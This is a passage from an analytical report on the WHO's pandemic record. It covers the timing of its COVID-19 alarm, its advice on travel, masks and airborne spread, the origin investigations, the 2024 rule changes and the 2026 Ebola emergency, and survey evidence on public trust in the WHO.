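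Those later closures less clearly defied the WHO, which had accepted at the end of February that restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak if a country used the few days gained to prepare. The early bans are more disputed. A group of health lawyers led by Roojin Habibi argued in *The Lancet* that many of them broke the Regulations, which let a state go beyond the WHO's advice only with scientific support. No court or committee ruled on whether they did.

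It is also unclear whether the advice was right. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the closure of Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 percent until mid-February. They also found that even severe limits on travel to and from China would do little in the long run unless countries reduced transmission at home. Given those results, governments could reasonably disagree about whether a few weeks' delay was worth the lost trade. In its advice, the WHO made that judgment for all of them, under rules that require it to avoid "unnecessary interference" with traffic.

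### What the Independent Panel found

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an independent review of the response. Tedros appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported a year later.

The Panel concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. It found the whole alarm system too slow, and thought the WHO could have warned countries earlier to assume that the virus was spreading between people. It was harsher on governments, most of which waited to see what would happen after the declaration instead of responding forcefully. It called February 2020 a "lost month". Countries that acted early, such as South Korea, Vietnam and New Zealand, did much better in the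 first year.

Rough arithmetic supports this order of blame. Known cases outside China rose from 83 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling roughly every five days. Part of that growth came from more testing, so this rate is only a guide. At that rate, cases would triple during an eight-day delay, but they multiplied more than 400 times in the 41 days between the two announcements. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had used the extra week, and most did not use the month after the actual declaration.

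### Deference to China or weak rules

One explanation for the slow alarm is that the WHO was too deferential to China. President Donald Trump made this charge in April 2020, and the public record gives it some support. In the WHO's statement of 30 January, the committee praised China's top leaders for their political commitment and openness, and it wanted the world to see the declaration as a sign of support and appreciation for China. Tedros had met President Xi Jinping in Beijing two days earlier.

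In recordings of internal meetings from January 2020, published by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained that China was giving them very little information, sometimes only minutes before state television broadcast it. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the government released it. This suggests that the WHO's public praise of China was more a tactic for getting information than a sign of real confidence. The praise still misled outsiders into thinking China was being open, when WHO officials were best placed to know that it was not.

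The other explanation is that the rules left the WHO dependent on the government it was supposed to check. It could not send investigators to Wuhan without China's permission. Article 11 generally stopped it from sharing what China had told it in confidence until it had declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. If it had offended Beijing, it might have lost the little information it was getting. Under these constraints, the WHO would probably have been polite to any large country, whoever led the organisation.

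The rules explain the first three weeks of January well, but not the last week. By 22 January the committee knew that the virus had spread between people and reached several countries, and nothing in the Regulations prevented Tedros from declaring a PHEIC with the support of half the committee. He did something similar for mpox two years later, with less support. Deference may have influenced that week, but a simpler possibility is that the committee, facing a yes-or-no choice with 557 confirmed cases, wanted more evidence, and Tedros did not want to overrule it. Neither explanation accounts for what happened in February, when the WHO had raised the alarm and governments were free to act.

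### What states changed afterwards

The Panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to investigate on site at short notice. Member states granted neither power in that form when they amended the Regulations in 2024. The amendments, set out in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), changed "may" to "should" in the rule on whether the WHO shares what it knows with other countries when a state refuses help with a serious outbreak. The WHO must still take that state's views into account, and its staff still have no right to enter the country.

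The most visible change is the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies

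The Director-General decides first whether there is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has properly begun. The committee of January 2020 had asked for an alert level below a PHEIC, which it could have agreed on sooner, but states added a level above it instead. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" and then dropped it. Temporary recommendations remain advice even in a pandemic emergency. The amendments give the WHO a larger role in getting vaccines and medicines to countries that need them, though states promise to help only as far as their laws and resources allow.

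The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in the eleven states that rejected them. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of changes in 2022 had longer to decide, and the effective date for them was a year later.

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. One clause denies the organisation's staff, including the Director-General, any authority to prescribe national laws or policies. It specifically lists travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns, the measures people feared most. The WHO never had these powers, but the clause would make it harder for a future Director-General to claim them.

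The Agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Poorer countries want vaccines in return for their samples, while richer ones have been warier of fixed obligations on their drug companies. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and to whom an advisory group should report (Ramakrishnan, 2026, in *WHO*). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) quotes one of the treaty's original architects on the danger of further delay. The new target is the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

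### The Ebola emergency of 2026

The amended Regulations had their first large test in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May without waiting for an Emergency Committee. He said in a speech, reported in allAfrica's *Uganda*, that no Director-General had done this before. He could do so because both governments agreed with him, and in that case Article 12 leaves the committee only the recommendations to discuss. But the article also lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider, so a stricter reader could object that he should have waited. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

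The WHO had ten confirmed cases at that point, eight in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Uganda's capital, Kampala, along with 246 suspected cases. So few were enough because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger undetected outbreak, according to the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Compared with January 2020, this was a fast decision on thin evidence, which could mean that the WHO learned from COVID-19. Someone who believes the WHO deferred to China could reply that it is easier to declare an emergency in Congo and Uganda than in China. One case cannot settle which explanation is right.

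Tedros decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency but did not explain which of the four conditions was missing. He took the same view after the committee met again in August, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The WHO repeated its 2020 travel advice in stronger words. It wrote that no country should close its borders, because such measures "have no basis in science" and drive people to unmonitored crossings. The United States announced entry restrictions the next day, according to *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas*, from the American public health agency CDC. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) also lists entry bans by Jordan, Bahrain and Canada. In July the United States stopped even its own citizens in Congo from flying home commercially until they had spent 21 days in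 a third country. The European Union followed the WHO's advice and turned down an American request to join the restrictions. The Dutch airline KLM still stopped flying to Uganda, partly because other countries would no longer admit its crews.

In June Tedros told reporters in Kampala that the restrictions on Uganda were unnecessary, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). In October Uganda, by then free of Ebola, barred people who had been in Congo from passing through. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reported that the ban followed positive tests in two such travellers on reaching Kenya and Nigeria. Those two cases make the phrase "no basis in science" look too strong. But Uganda's health ministry also asked communities to report people crossing the border by unauthorised routes, a problem the WHO had warned about.

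A prompt declaration did not contain the disease. The WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November, and names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. Of the 720 most recent deaths, 452 occurred outside treatment centres. In August, the Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) had called for much faster work on funding, community engagement and access to tests and treatments, which a declaration can request but not provide.

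### Too much authority or too little

The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the WHO has too much authority when they rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025. They objected that the amendments used vague terms, expanded the WHO's role in emergencies and had received too little public scrutiny. Kennedy also thought the amendments could lead to propaganda and censorship, and that the United States could cooperate with other countries without giving up sovereignty.

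This is weak as a claim about legal power, since the amendments don't let the WHO order governments to do anything, but it is more plausible as a claim about influence. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen describes how the WHO advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto during the 2003 SARS outbreak, although its members had never clearly given it that role. States then wrote much of this practice into the 2005 Regulations. Such advice can cost a city a great deal of money even though nobody has to follow it, and a power that an organisation takes in a crisis may become permanent.

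The Independent Panel thought that the WHO had too little authority, and so does the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti. His paper *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (2020) argues that the WHO's founders treated global health as a technical matter of coordination, in which every state gains by sharing what it knows. But a government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists while its neighbours benefit. This gives it a reason to keep quiet, and an organisation that can offer only expertise can do little to counter that incentive.

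The bans of 2026 fit this argument, because Uganda was open about its cases and other countries still banned its travellers. The remedy depends on which failure one wants to prevent. A right to send inspectors to Wuhan might have brought the alarm forward by weeks, but it would not have helped in February 2020, when governments had the warning and waited. A power to give governments orders might have made them act, but it would also have allowed the WHO to forbid the border closures that many of them had good reason to want.

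## WHO advice on masks, airborne spread and the origin of the virus

The WHO's critics object above all to three scientific claims it made during the pandemic: that healthy people did not need masks, that the virus was not airborne, and that the virus was extremely unlikely to have come from a laboratory.

A scientific body can misjudge the evidence it has, correct itself too slowly when better evidence arrives, or depend on a government that withholds evidence. These failures need different remedies. Better scientists might avoid a misjudgement, but they cannot analyse hospital records that a government refuses to share.

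### Masks

The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the community, during home care* (2020), dated 19 March, assumed that the virus spread by touch or in droplets from someone about a metre away. It told people without symptoms that they did not need a medical mask, and advised against cloth masks under any circumstances. The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), dated 6 April, no longer objected to cloth masks but did not recommend them. The WHO still wanted the public to leave medical masks to health workers.

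The WHO did not at first recommend masks for the general public, partly because the evidence was weak. Trials of masks against influenza had mostly found little or no benefit outside hospitals, and nobody had yet run a trial against COVID-19. Masks were also scarce. In early March the WHO estimated that the response needed 89 million medical masks a month, and reported that their price had risen sixfold. It also worried that people in masks would become careless about washing their hands and keeping their distance.

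These reasons were compatible, because a nurse who spends a whole shift close to infected patients is exposed to far more virus than a shopper. They still seemed contradictory to many people, since a mask that did nothing for a shopper seemed unlikely to do much for a nurse. Scarcity, however, was not a reason to advise against cloth masks that people could sew at home.

Several governments and scientists disagreed with the WHO at the time. The Czech government made face coverings compulsory in mid-March. Later that month George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, told *Science* that Europeans and Americans were making a big mistake by not wearing masks. The American CDC recommended cloth coverings on 3 April. Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, and her colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that governments should not wait for trials, because masks might save many lives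 and would do little harm if they failed. Evidence was also growing that people could pass on the virus before they felt ill, so giving masks only to people with symptoms was much less useful.

On 5 June, the WHO changed its advice and called on governments to encourage masks where the virus was widespread and people could not keep apart, with medical masks for people over 60 or already ill. Dawn's *WHO supports masks where virus widespread, distancing tough* (2020) reports that the recommended fabric mask had three layers of different materials. Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies director, called wearing one "an altruistic act" because its main purpose was to protect other people.

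The National Health Commission's *WHO recommends wider use of face masks to curb COVID-19* (2020) quotes Tedros presenting the change as a response to "evolving evidence". He did not say that the earlier advice had been a mistake. There was some new evidence. HSToday's *New Research Leads WHO to Change its Stance on Face Masks* mentions studies from the preceding weeks, and a WHO-commissioned review, published in *The Lancet* on 1 June, linked masks to a much lower risk of infection. But most of the studies in that review came from hospitals, and the certainty of the result was low. The WHO still said in its June guidance that it had no direct evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community.

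In April the WHO treated the lack of good trials as a reason not to recommend masks, but in June it recommended them without such trials. The evidence had therefore changed less than the amount of evidence the WHO required. Deciding how much evidence to require, given the harm each kind of mistake would do, is the problem of inductive risk. The June policy makes more sense for a minor precaution, since wearing a cloth mask unnecessarily does much less harm than catching a dangerous disease that a mask could have prevented.

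Later trials suggest that the WHO's early advice on masks was less foolish than its critics often claim. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people, 1.8 percent of those told to wear surgical masks were infected, compared with 2.1 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily have been chance. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in hundreds of villages in Bangladesh and found about 9 percent fewer symptomatic infections there than in villages without the campaign. The WHO was right in early 2020 that the evidence was weak, but it drew the wrong conclusion from that and took two months longer than the CDC to change its mind.

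### Airborne spread

The WHO made a clearer mistake on 28 March 2020, when it posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media. It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. If that was right, people could protect themselves by staying about a metre apart and washing their hands. But if the virus also floated in much smaller particles, called aerosols, it could infect someone across a badly ventilated room, and ventilation might matter more than cleaning surfaces.

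There was already reason to doubt the WHO's claim. Earlier that month, Neeltje van Doremalen and colleagues had reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus could still infect cells after three hours in an aerosol, the full length of their experiment. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 53 fell ill. The *Los Angeles Times* described the outbreak the day after the WHO's post. In a scientific brief that weekend, the WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had reported no airborne spread. But investigators who expected the virus to spread by droplets had mostly traced close contacts, so they were unlikely to notice infections across a room.

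This evidence did not prove that the virus was airborne, and a cautious scientist could have said in March that nobody knew. The WHO instead announced as fact, in capital letters, that the virus was not airborne, which was an error even on the evidence available at the time.

Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, led a group of 36 scientists who raised the matter with the WHO within days. A video meeting in early April changed little. In July, she and the American researcher Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, that asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led the WHO's work on infection control, replied that evidence was emerging but not definitive. Two days later the WHO accepted that short-range spread by aerosols could not be ruled out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms.

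The WHO published detailed advice on ventilation in March 2021, and in April it added inhaled aerosols to its web page on how people catch the disease. The page did not use the word "airborne" until December 2021, almost 21 months after the post. According to Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID*, the WHO then wrote that people could catch the virus "when infectious particles that pass through the air are inhaled at short range".

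The WHO made the December change by editing a web page, without telling the public that its earlier claim had been wrong. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, that the WHO had been slow to change its mind and then reluctant to tell people that it had. He thought it feared losing credibility. But many people had already heard the original claim, and the edit was unlikely to reach them.

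In November 2022, Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said that the organisation should have announced airborne spread much earlier, given the evidence it had (Nogrady, 2024). Her statement contradicts the defence that the WHO merely followed the science as it developed.

In April 2024 the WHO and four public health agencies, including those of the United States and China, published a report on terminology. Doctors had traditionally called particles wider than five micrometres "droplets" and smaller ones "aerosols", which implied that only the smaller ones could float. The report replaced both terms with "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes. A person can inhale them or have them land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth, and both count as spread "through the air".

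The report supports part of the WHO's defence, that specialists had been using "airborne" to mean different things. A hospital doctor might reserve the word for measles, which can infect people far away, while a physicist would use it for anything that floats. But the WHO had addressed its March 2020 post to the public, and most people would have taken "NOT airborne" to mean that they could not catch the disease from the air.

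### The infection-control advisers

Much of the WHO's position came from a panel of outside specialists, the Infection Prevention and Control Guidance Development Group. Its members worked mainly in clinical medicine and hospital infection control. They knew a great deal about protecting staff and patients but did not specialize in the physics of floating particles. Most of the aerosol scientists the WHO heard from were outside the group.

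Greenhalgh told Lewis that the members' medical training and the prevailing medical view of how respiratory diseases spread had misled them. They tended to discount laboratory work on aerosols and reports of outbreaks. They accepted that aerosols mattered in certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, but not that talking or singing commonly spread them.

The panel's standard of proof was also uneven. Medical guidelines usually rank randomised trials near the top and single outbreaks near the bottom. This works well for comparing drugs, but no ethics committee would let researchers infect a group of people to see how the virus crosses a room. In March 2021 a WHO-funded review, whose authors included the panel's chair, John Conly, found no firm proof of airborne spread because researchers had rarely grown live virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and colleagues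 replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had grown measles or tuberculosis from room air either, yet doctors accept that both are airborne. The droplet theory had never had to pass the same test because it was the accepted view, and the burden of proof fell on those who doubted it.

The panel had practical reasons to be strict. Classifying a disease as airborne normally requires hospitals to use special isolation rooms and tight-fitting respirators, which were scarce in 2020 and which many poorer countries could not afford. Wrongly classifying COVID-19 as airborne might have diverted equipment from the workers who needed it most. May Chu, an epidemiologist at the University of Colorado, defended the WHO in CU Anschutz's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), saying it tended to be conservative because it did not want to publish information that later proved incorrect.

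That is a reasonable defence of saying too little, but the WHO had claimed more than it knew. It could have told the public that it did not know whether the virus was airborne and recommended fresh air in the meantime, without requiring respirators for all nurses. It did recommend ventilation long before it used the word "airborne". In March 2022, critics quoted in Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID* (2022) still thought its account of how the virus spread was unclear.

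It helped that the WHO's advice was not binding. From March 2020 Japanese officials told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, which made sense if the virus could build up in indoor air. If the WHO had been able to decide which precautions governments could take, Japan might have had to wait until the WHO's advisers changed their minds. A body that can bind states can spread its mistakes as easily as its knowledge, and may find those mistakes harder to notice if no country is allowed to try anything else.

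### The joint mission with China

The search for the virus's origin went wrong in a different way, starting from a request that assumed part of the answer. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an investigation to identify "the zoonotic source of the virus" (WHO, 2021). "Zoonotic" means that a disease came from an animal.

The WHO (2020) published broader terms of reference for the work in China and promised not to exclude any hypothesis. But the studies it listed covered hospital and death records, interviews with early patients, stored blood, sewage, and the animals and goods sold at Wuhan's Huanan market, and did not include an inspection of any laboratory. Laboratory workers appeared only as one of several groups whose stored blood the team might test.

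The WHO chose the foreign scientists, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus*. Seventeen of them worked with 17 Chinese scientists, and all 34 had to agree on the conclusions, according to JSChina's *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021). The Chinese scientists, many of whom worked for state institutions, could therefore block any conclusion their government would dislike.

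The foreign team was in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the team, later said that it had asked for the individual records of 174 early patients and received only a summary. Representatives of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, assured the team that the institute had followed proper safety procedures, but nobody inspected the laboratory to check.

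The joint report of 30 March said the virus had most likely reached people through an intermediate animal, and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, told reporters that the members had ranked the possible origins by discussing them until they agreed, according to Health Policy Watch. In August he told Danish television that the Chinese side had at first not wanted the report to mention a laboratory at all, and had agreed on condition that it did not recommend any specific studies of a possible laboratory origin.

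Tedros criticised the conclusion on the day the report appeared. "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," he said, according to Axios' *WHO chief* (2021), and he called for further investigation of a possible laboratory accident. He also said that team members had struggled to get raw data (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). The team was wrong to call an accident extremely unlikely, since it could hardly know that without examining the laboratories. But here the WHO's most senior official corrected the error within hours rather than months.

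The correction produced no more evidence. In July Tedros again asked China for raw data from the early days of the pandemic, according to Devex. The WHO wanted the next phase to include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China rejected the plan that month. The WHO's defence is that it had to choose between a mission on terms China would accept and no mission. That justifies going to Wuhan, but not putting the WHO's name to a confident finding that the mission could not support.

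### The 2025 report on origins

Later in 2021 Tedros set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 international experts. The group met 52 times and published its findings on 27 June 2025 as the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. The group judged that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus jumped naturally from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not determine when or where this happened.

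The strongest evidence for an animal origin came from the Huanan market. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. Many early patients with no known link to the market lived nearby, although doctors may have looked harder for cases in that area. But an infected person could have brought the virus to the market. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source.

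SAGO found no good scientific support for the idea that someone had deliberately engineered the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out an accident during research, because it lacked the records it needed. China had not provided:

- 508 genetic sequences from patients in January and February 2020
- detailed information on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them
- health records of laboratory staff, and records of safety procedures and research at the Wuhan laboratories

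China proposed instead that investigators look at laboratories in other countries. Other governments also withheld information. The WHO asked several of them for the material behind their intelligence assessments and got none of it; Germany answered that it was still preparing its report. In 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other American agencies favoured an animal source.

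The SAGO members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the group to leave their names off the report's list of authors. A fourth member, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication and asked for the same. Maria Guzman of Cuba signed, but objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. The remaining authors still published a finding that China disliked, which the joint mission's unanimity rule would probably have prevented.

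Scientists outside the group criticised both the report and coverage of the debate. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic who thought the report added almost nothing to the work of a few independent investigators. Virologists writing in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025) objected to "false balance" in coverage of the debate, since the evidence for an animal source was much stronger. Tedros said all hypotheses "must remain on the table", according to the WHO (2025).

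The virologists are right that the two explanations do not have equal support, but the available evidence is not a fair sample of what exists. Chinese researchers published at least some of their data from the market, but nobody outside China has seen the laboratories' staff health records. An animal origin can be the best-supported explanation while an accident remains possible. China's refusal does not prove an accident, because a government might also reject inspections out of pride or to avoid setting a precedent. But after refusing, China cannot expect others to treat the absence of records as evidence that nothing happened.

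This dependence differs from the mistake about airborne spread, which the WHO could have corrected by listening to different experts. In April 2026 the WHO proposed 24 members for SAGO's second term (*Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group*, 2026). Eight had signed the 2025 report, and none of the 24 works in mainland China. The new group can ask for the Wuhan records again, but it has no more power to obtain them than the old one had.

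## How public and government trust in the WHO changed

The WHO's errors during the pandemic, including its advice on masks and its denial that the virus was airborne, gave people who followed events closely reasons to trust it less. Surveys show a smaller and less certain loss of trust than those errors might suggest. Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about the WHO twice, so most of their results can't show how trust changed over time.

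Their questions also measure different things. Some measure trust in the WHO, and others measure approval of what it did, belief that one's country gains from membership, or support for giving the WHO power over one's government. Someone in Ohio might think that the WHO handled COVID-19 badly, still be glad that it tracks new flu strains, and never want it to decide whether schools there open.

### American polls since 2020

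The United States has some of the most detailed polling on the WHO. Singh's *The American Public Trusts the WHO. That’s Vitally Important* reports a poll from the start of the pandemic. Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans’ views of the World Health Organization* covers 2021 and 2024, and Verasight's *Americans can't agree on which public-health source to trust most* covers late 2025.

| Date | Sample | What the question measured | Result | Source |
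|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2020 | US public | Trust in the WHO to manage the response to international outbreaks | 77% trusted it | Singh |
| 1–7 February 2021 | 2,596 adults | Approval of the WHO's handling of COVID-19 | 55% good job, 42% bad job | Pew Research Center |
| 1–7 February 2021 | 2,596 adults | Benefit to the US from WHO membership | 65% a great deal or a fair amount | Pew Research Center |
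| 1–7 April 2024 | 3,600 adults | Benefit to the US from WHO membership | 58% a great deal or a fair amount | Pew Research Center |
| 14–20 November 2025 | 1,000 adults | The one source of health information that people trust most | 18% international organisations such as the WHO | Verasight |

Only the two results on membership come from the same question, so the last column does not show a fall from 77 percent to 18.

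In March 2020, Americans ranked the WHO above every other institution in the poll, including the armed forces. They were mostly expressing hope, since the WHO had been dealing with COVID-19 for barely two months. More than three quarters also held it responsible for slowing the spread of the virus, even though governments do not have to follow its advice. Only individuals were held responsible by a larger share.

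The 55 percent who approved of the WHO's work in 2021 can't be compared directly with that 77 percent, because people can trust an organisation's advice and still think it did a poor job. In the same survey, the WHO was rated higher for its handling of the outbreak than the United States (42 percent) and China (43 percent), but lower than the European Union (61 percent) and Germany (72 percent).

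The best American evidence that trust declined comes from a question about WHO membership. Pew Research Center asked Americans how much, "if at all", the US benefits from being a member (*Spring 2024 Global Attitudes Survey*, 2025). The share who answered "a great deal" fell from 33 to 25 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the share who answered "a fair amount" rose from 32 to 34 percent. Some people seem to have become less enthusiastic about the WHO without turning against it.

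In 2021, Democrats were 50 points more likely than Republicans to see a benefit. By 2024 the gap was 41 points, with about eight in ten Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans seeing one. Since the gap narrowed as the overall share fell, Democrats must account for most of the decline. The overall share fell by 7 points and the gap by 9, so if the two parties were about equally large in both samples, the share fell by about 11 or 12 points among Democrats and 2 or 3 among Republicans. One likely reason is that the first survey took place a few weeks after President Joe Biden cancelled Trump's first attempt to leave the WHO, when Democrats had just been defending American membership. By 2024 the subject had largely dropped out of the news.

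The low figure from November 2025, 18 percent, comes from a question that let people choose only one source, so it excludes anyone who trusts the WHO a great deal but trusts the local clinic slightly more. International organisations still came ahead of the federal government (15 percent) and local government (11 percent). Another 15 percent had equal confidence in all the sources, and the largest group, 22 percent, had confidence in none.

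### Surveys in other countries

There is less evidence from Europe. *Risk communication during COVID-19*, published in 2021, reported that 59.8 percent of people surveyed in seven European countries during the first wave trusted the WHO's information about the disease. Trust was lower in the countries that the virus had hit hardest, but a single survey cannot show whether people there blamed the WHO for what was happening around them or had trusted it less all along.

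*In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust?* compares trust in several kinds of institution across eight places, on a scale from 1 to 10. Global health organisations, which include the WHO, scored 6.97 on average, compared with 7.30 for national health organisations and 7.83 for health experts.

| Place | National health organisations | Global health organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 7.97 | 7.63 |
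| New Zealand | 7.81 | 6.90 |
| Canada | 7.65 | 7.19 |
| England | 7.59 | 7.03 |
| Belgium | 7.07 | 6.69 |
| United States | 7.05 | 6.83 |
| Switzerland | 6.91 | 6.35 |
| Hong Kong | 6.37 | 6.54 |

People mostly trusted global organisations a little less than their own country's. The gap was widest in New Zealand, whose government kept the virus out for most of the first year. Hong Kong, where many people had been protesting against the government in 2019, was the only place where people trusted global organisations more. Trust in a global organisation therefore seems to depend partly on the national alternative, which makes it hard to judge the WHO's own work from a trust score.

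### The study of 40 countries

In *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how the pandemic itself affected trust. They analysed the answers of 44,775 people in 40 countries to the World Values Survey, which uses the same questionnaire in each country. They counted respondents as confident in the WHO if they said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in it.

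Between 2017 and 2019, 59.1 percent of 34,865 participants had confidence in the WHO, compared with 75.5 percent of 9,910 participants in 2020. The researchers still concluded that the pandemic had damaged confidence, and reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.54 (a ratio below 1 indicates a negative effect).

Both results can come from the same data because they measure different things. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. The odds of confidence were 0.591 / 0.409 = 1.44 before the pandemic and 0.755 / 0.245 = 3.08 in 2020, so they were 2.13 times as high in 2020. The 0.54 comes from a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

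log odds of confidence = a + b × period + c × severity + d × (period × severity) + controls

"Period" is 1 for people who took part in 2020 and 0 for everyone else. "Severity" is a country's recorded cases per head in 2020, in standard deviations above or below the average country. The controls include age, education, religion and interest in politics. The odds ratio of 0.54 is e^d, the effect of the combined term. It shows how the difference between the two periods varies with severity, not whether confidence rose or fell overall.

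If the raw ratio of 2.13 applied to a country of average severity, each additional standard deviation of severity would multiply that ratio by 0.54.

| Country's severity | Odds of confidence in 2020, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 2.13 / 0.54 = 3.94 |
| Average | 2.13 |
| One standard deviation above average | 2.13 × 0.54 = 1.15 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 2.13 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.62 |

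On these numbers, confidence would be higher in 2020 everywhere except in the countries with the most recorded cases. Guo and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that the likelihood of people having confidence in the WHO had halved. An odds ratio is not a ratio of likelihoods, and theirs does not compare people before the pandemic with people during it.

The more serious problem is who took part at each point in time. The method, difference-in-differences, normally follows the same places over time. To learn whether a new factory harms people's lungs, researchers might measure lung function in a town that gets the factory and a town that doesn't, before and after it opens. If they measured different towns before and after, they could not separate the factory's effect from existing differences between the towns.

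The World Values Survey ran only once in each country in this round, and in most countries it finished before 2020, according to the fieldwork dates in EVS/WVS (2021). The interviews in Canada, Ethiopia, Iran, Myanmar, Tajikistan, Ukraine and Zimbabwe all took place in 2020. Those in Guatemala, Kyrgyzstan, New Zealand, Nicaragua, Singapore and Vietnam started in 2019 and finished in the first months of 2020, so they come closest to a comparison over time within one country. But interviews finished on 5 January in Nicaragua and 21 January in Vietnam, before the WHO had declared an emergency.

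The rise from 59.1 to 75.5 percent is thus mostly a comparison between different countries. Americans, for example, answered in the spring of 2017. Some of the countries surveyed in 2020 may have had high confidence in the WHO for years, perhaps because it does more visible work there. The difference in countries could also explain why 52 percent of the later group lived in rural areas, compared with only 30 percent of the earlier one.

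The 0.54 figure has the same weakness. Richer countries tested more people and so recorded more cases. If people in those countries already had less confidence in the WHO, the figure could reflect that earlier difference rather than an effect of the virus. The measure of severity also includes every case from 2020, even those recorded after the interviews. Tajikistan's interviews, for example, ended on 9 February, so cases there in the summer could not have affected the answers.

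Guo and colleagues found their strongest effect, an odds ratio of 0.35, among people who took part from April 2020. According to the EVS/WVS dates, interviews were still under way by then only in Iran, Ukraine and Canada, and three countries are far too few to separate the effect of the virus from other differences between them. When the researchers measured severity by deaths instead of cases, the overall effect was much weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.82 instead of 0.54. The study is not good evidence that the pandemic reduced confidence in the WHO, and its raw figures are no better evidence that confidence rose.

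### Experiments on what changes people's minds

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving different information to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. *Crisis affectedness, elite cues and IO public legitimacy* (2022) reports experiments on the WHO with about 4,400 people in Austria, Germany and Turkey. It starts from the idea that a crisis draws attention to the organisation responsible for dealing with it. Worried people may then look to that organisation for help and think better of it, while politicians may blame it for the crisis and lower its standing. The experiments found preliminary evidence of both effects. What politicians said about the WHO also influenced how much people's worries improved their opinion of it.

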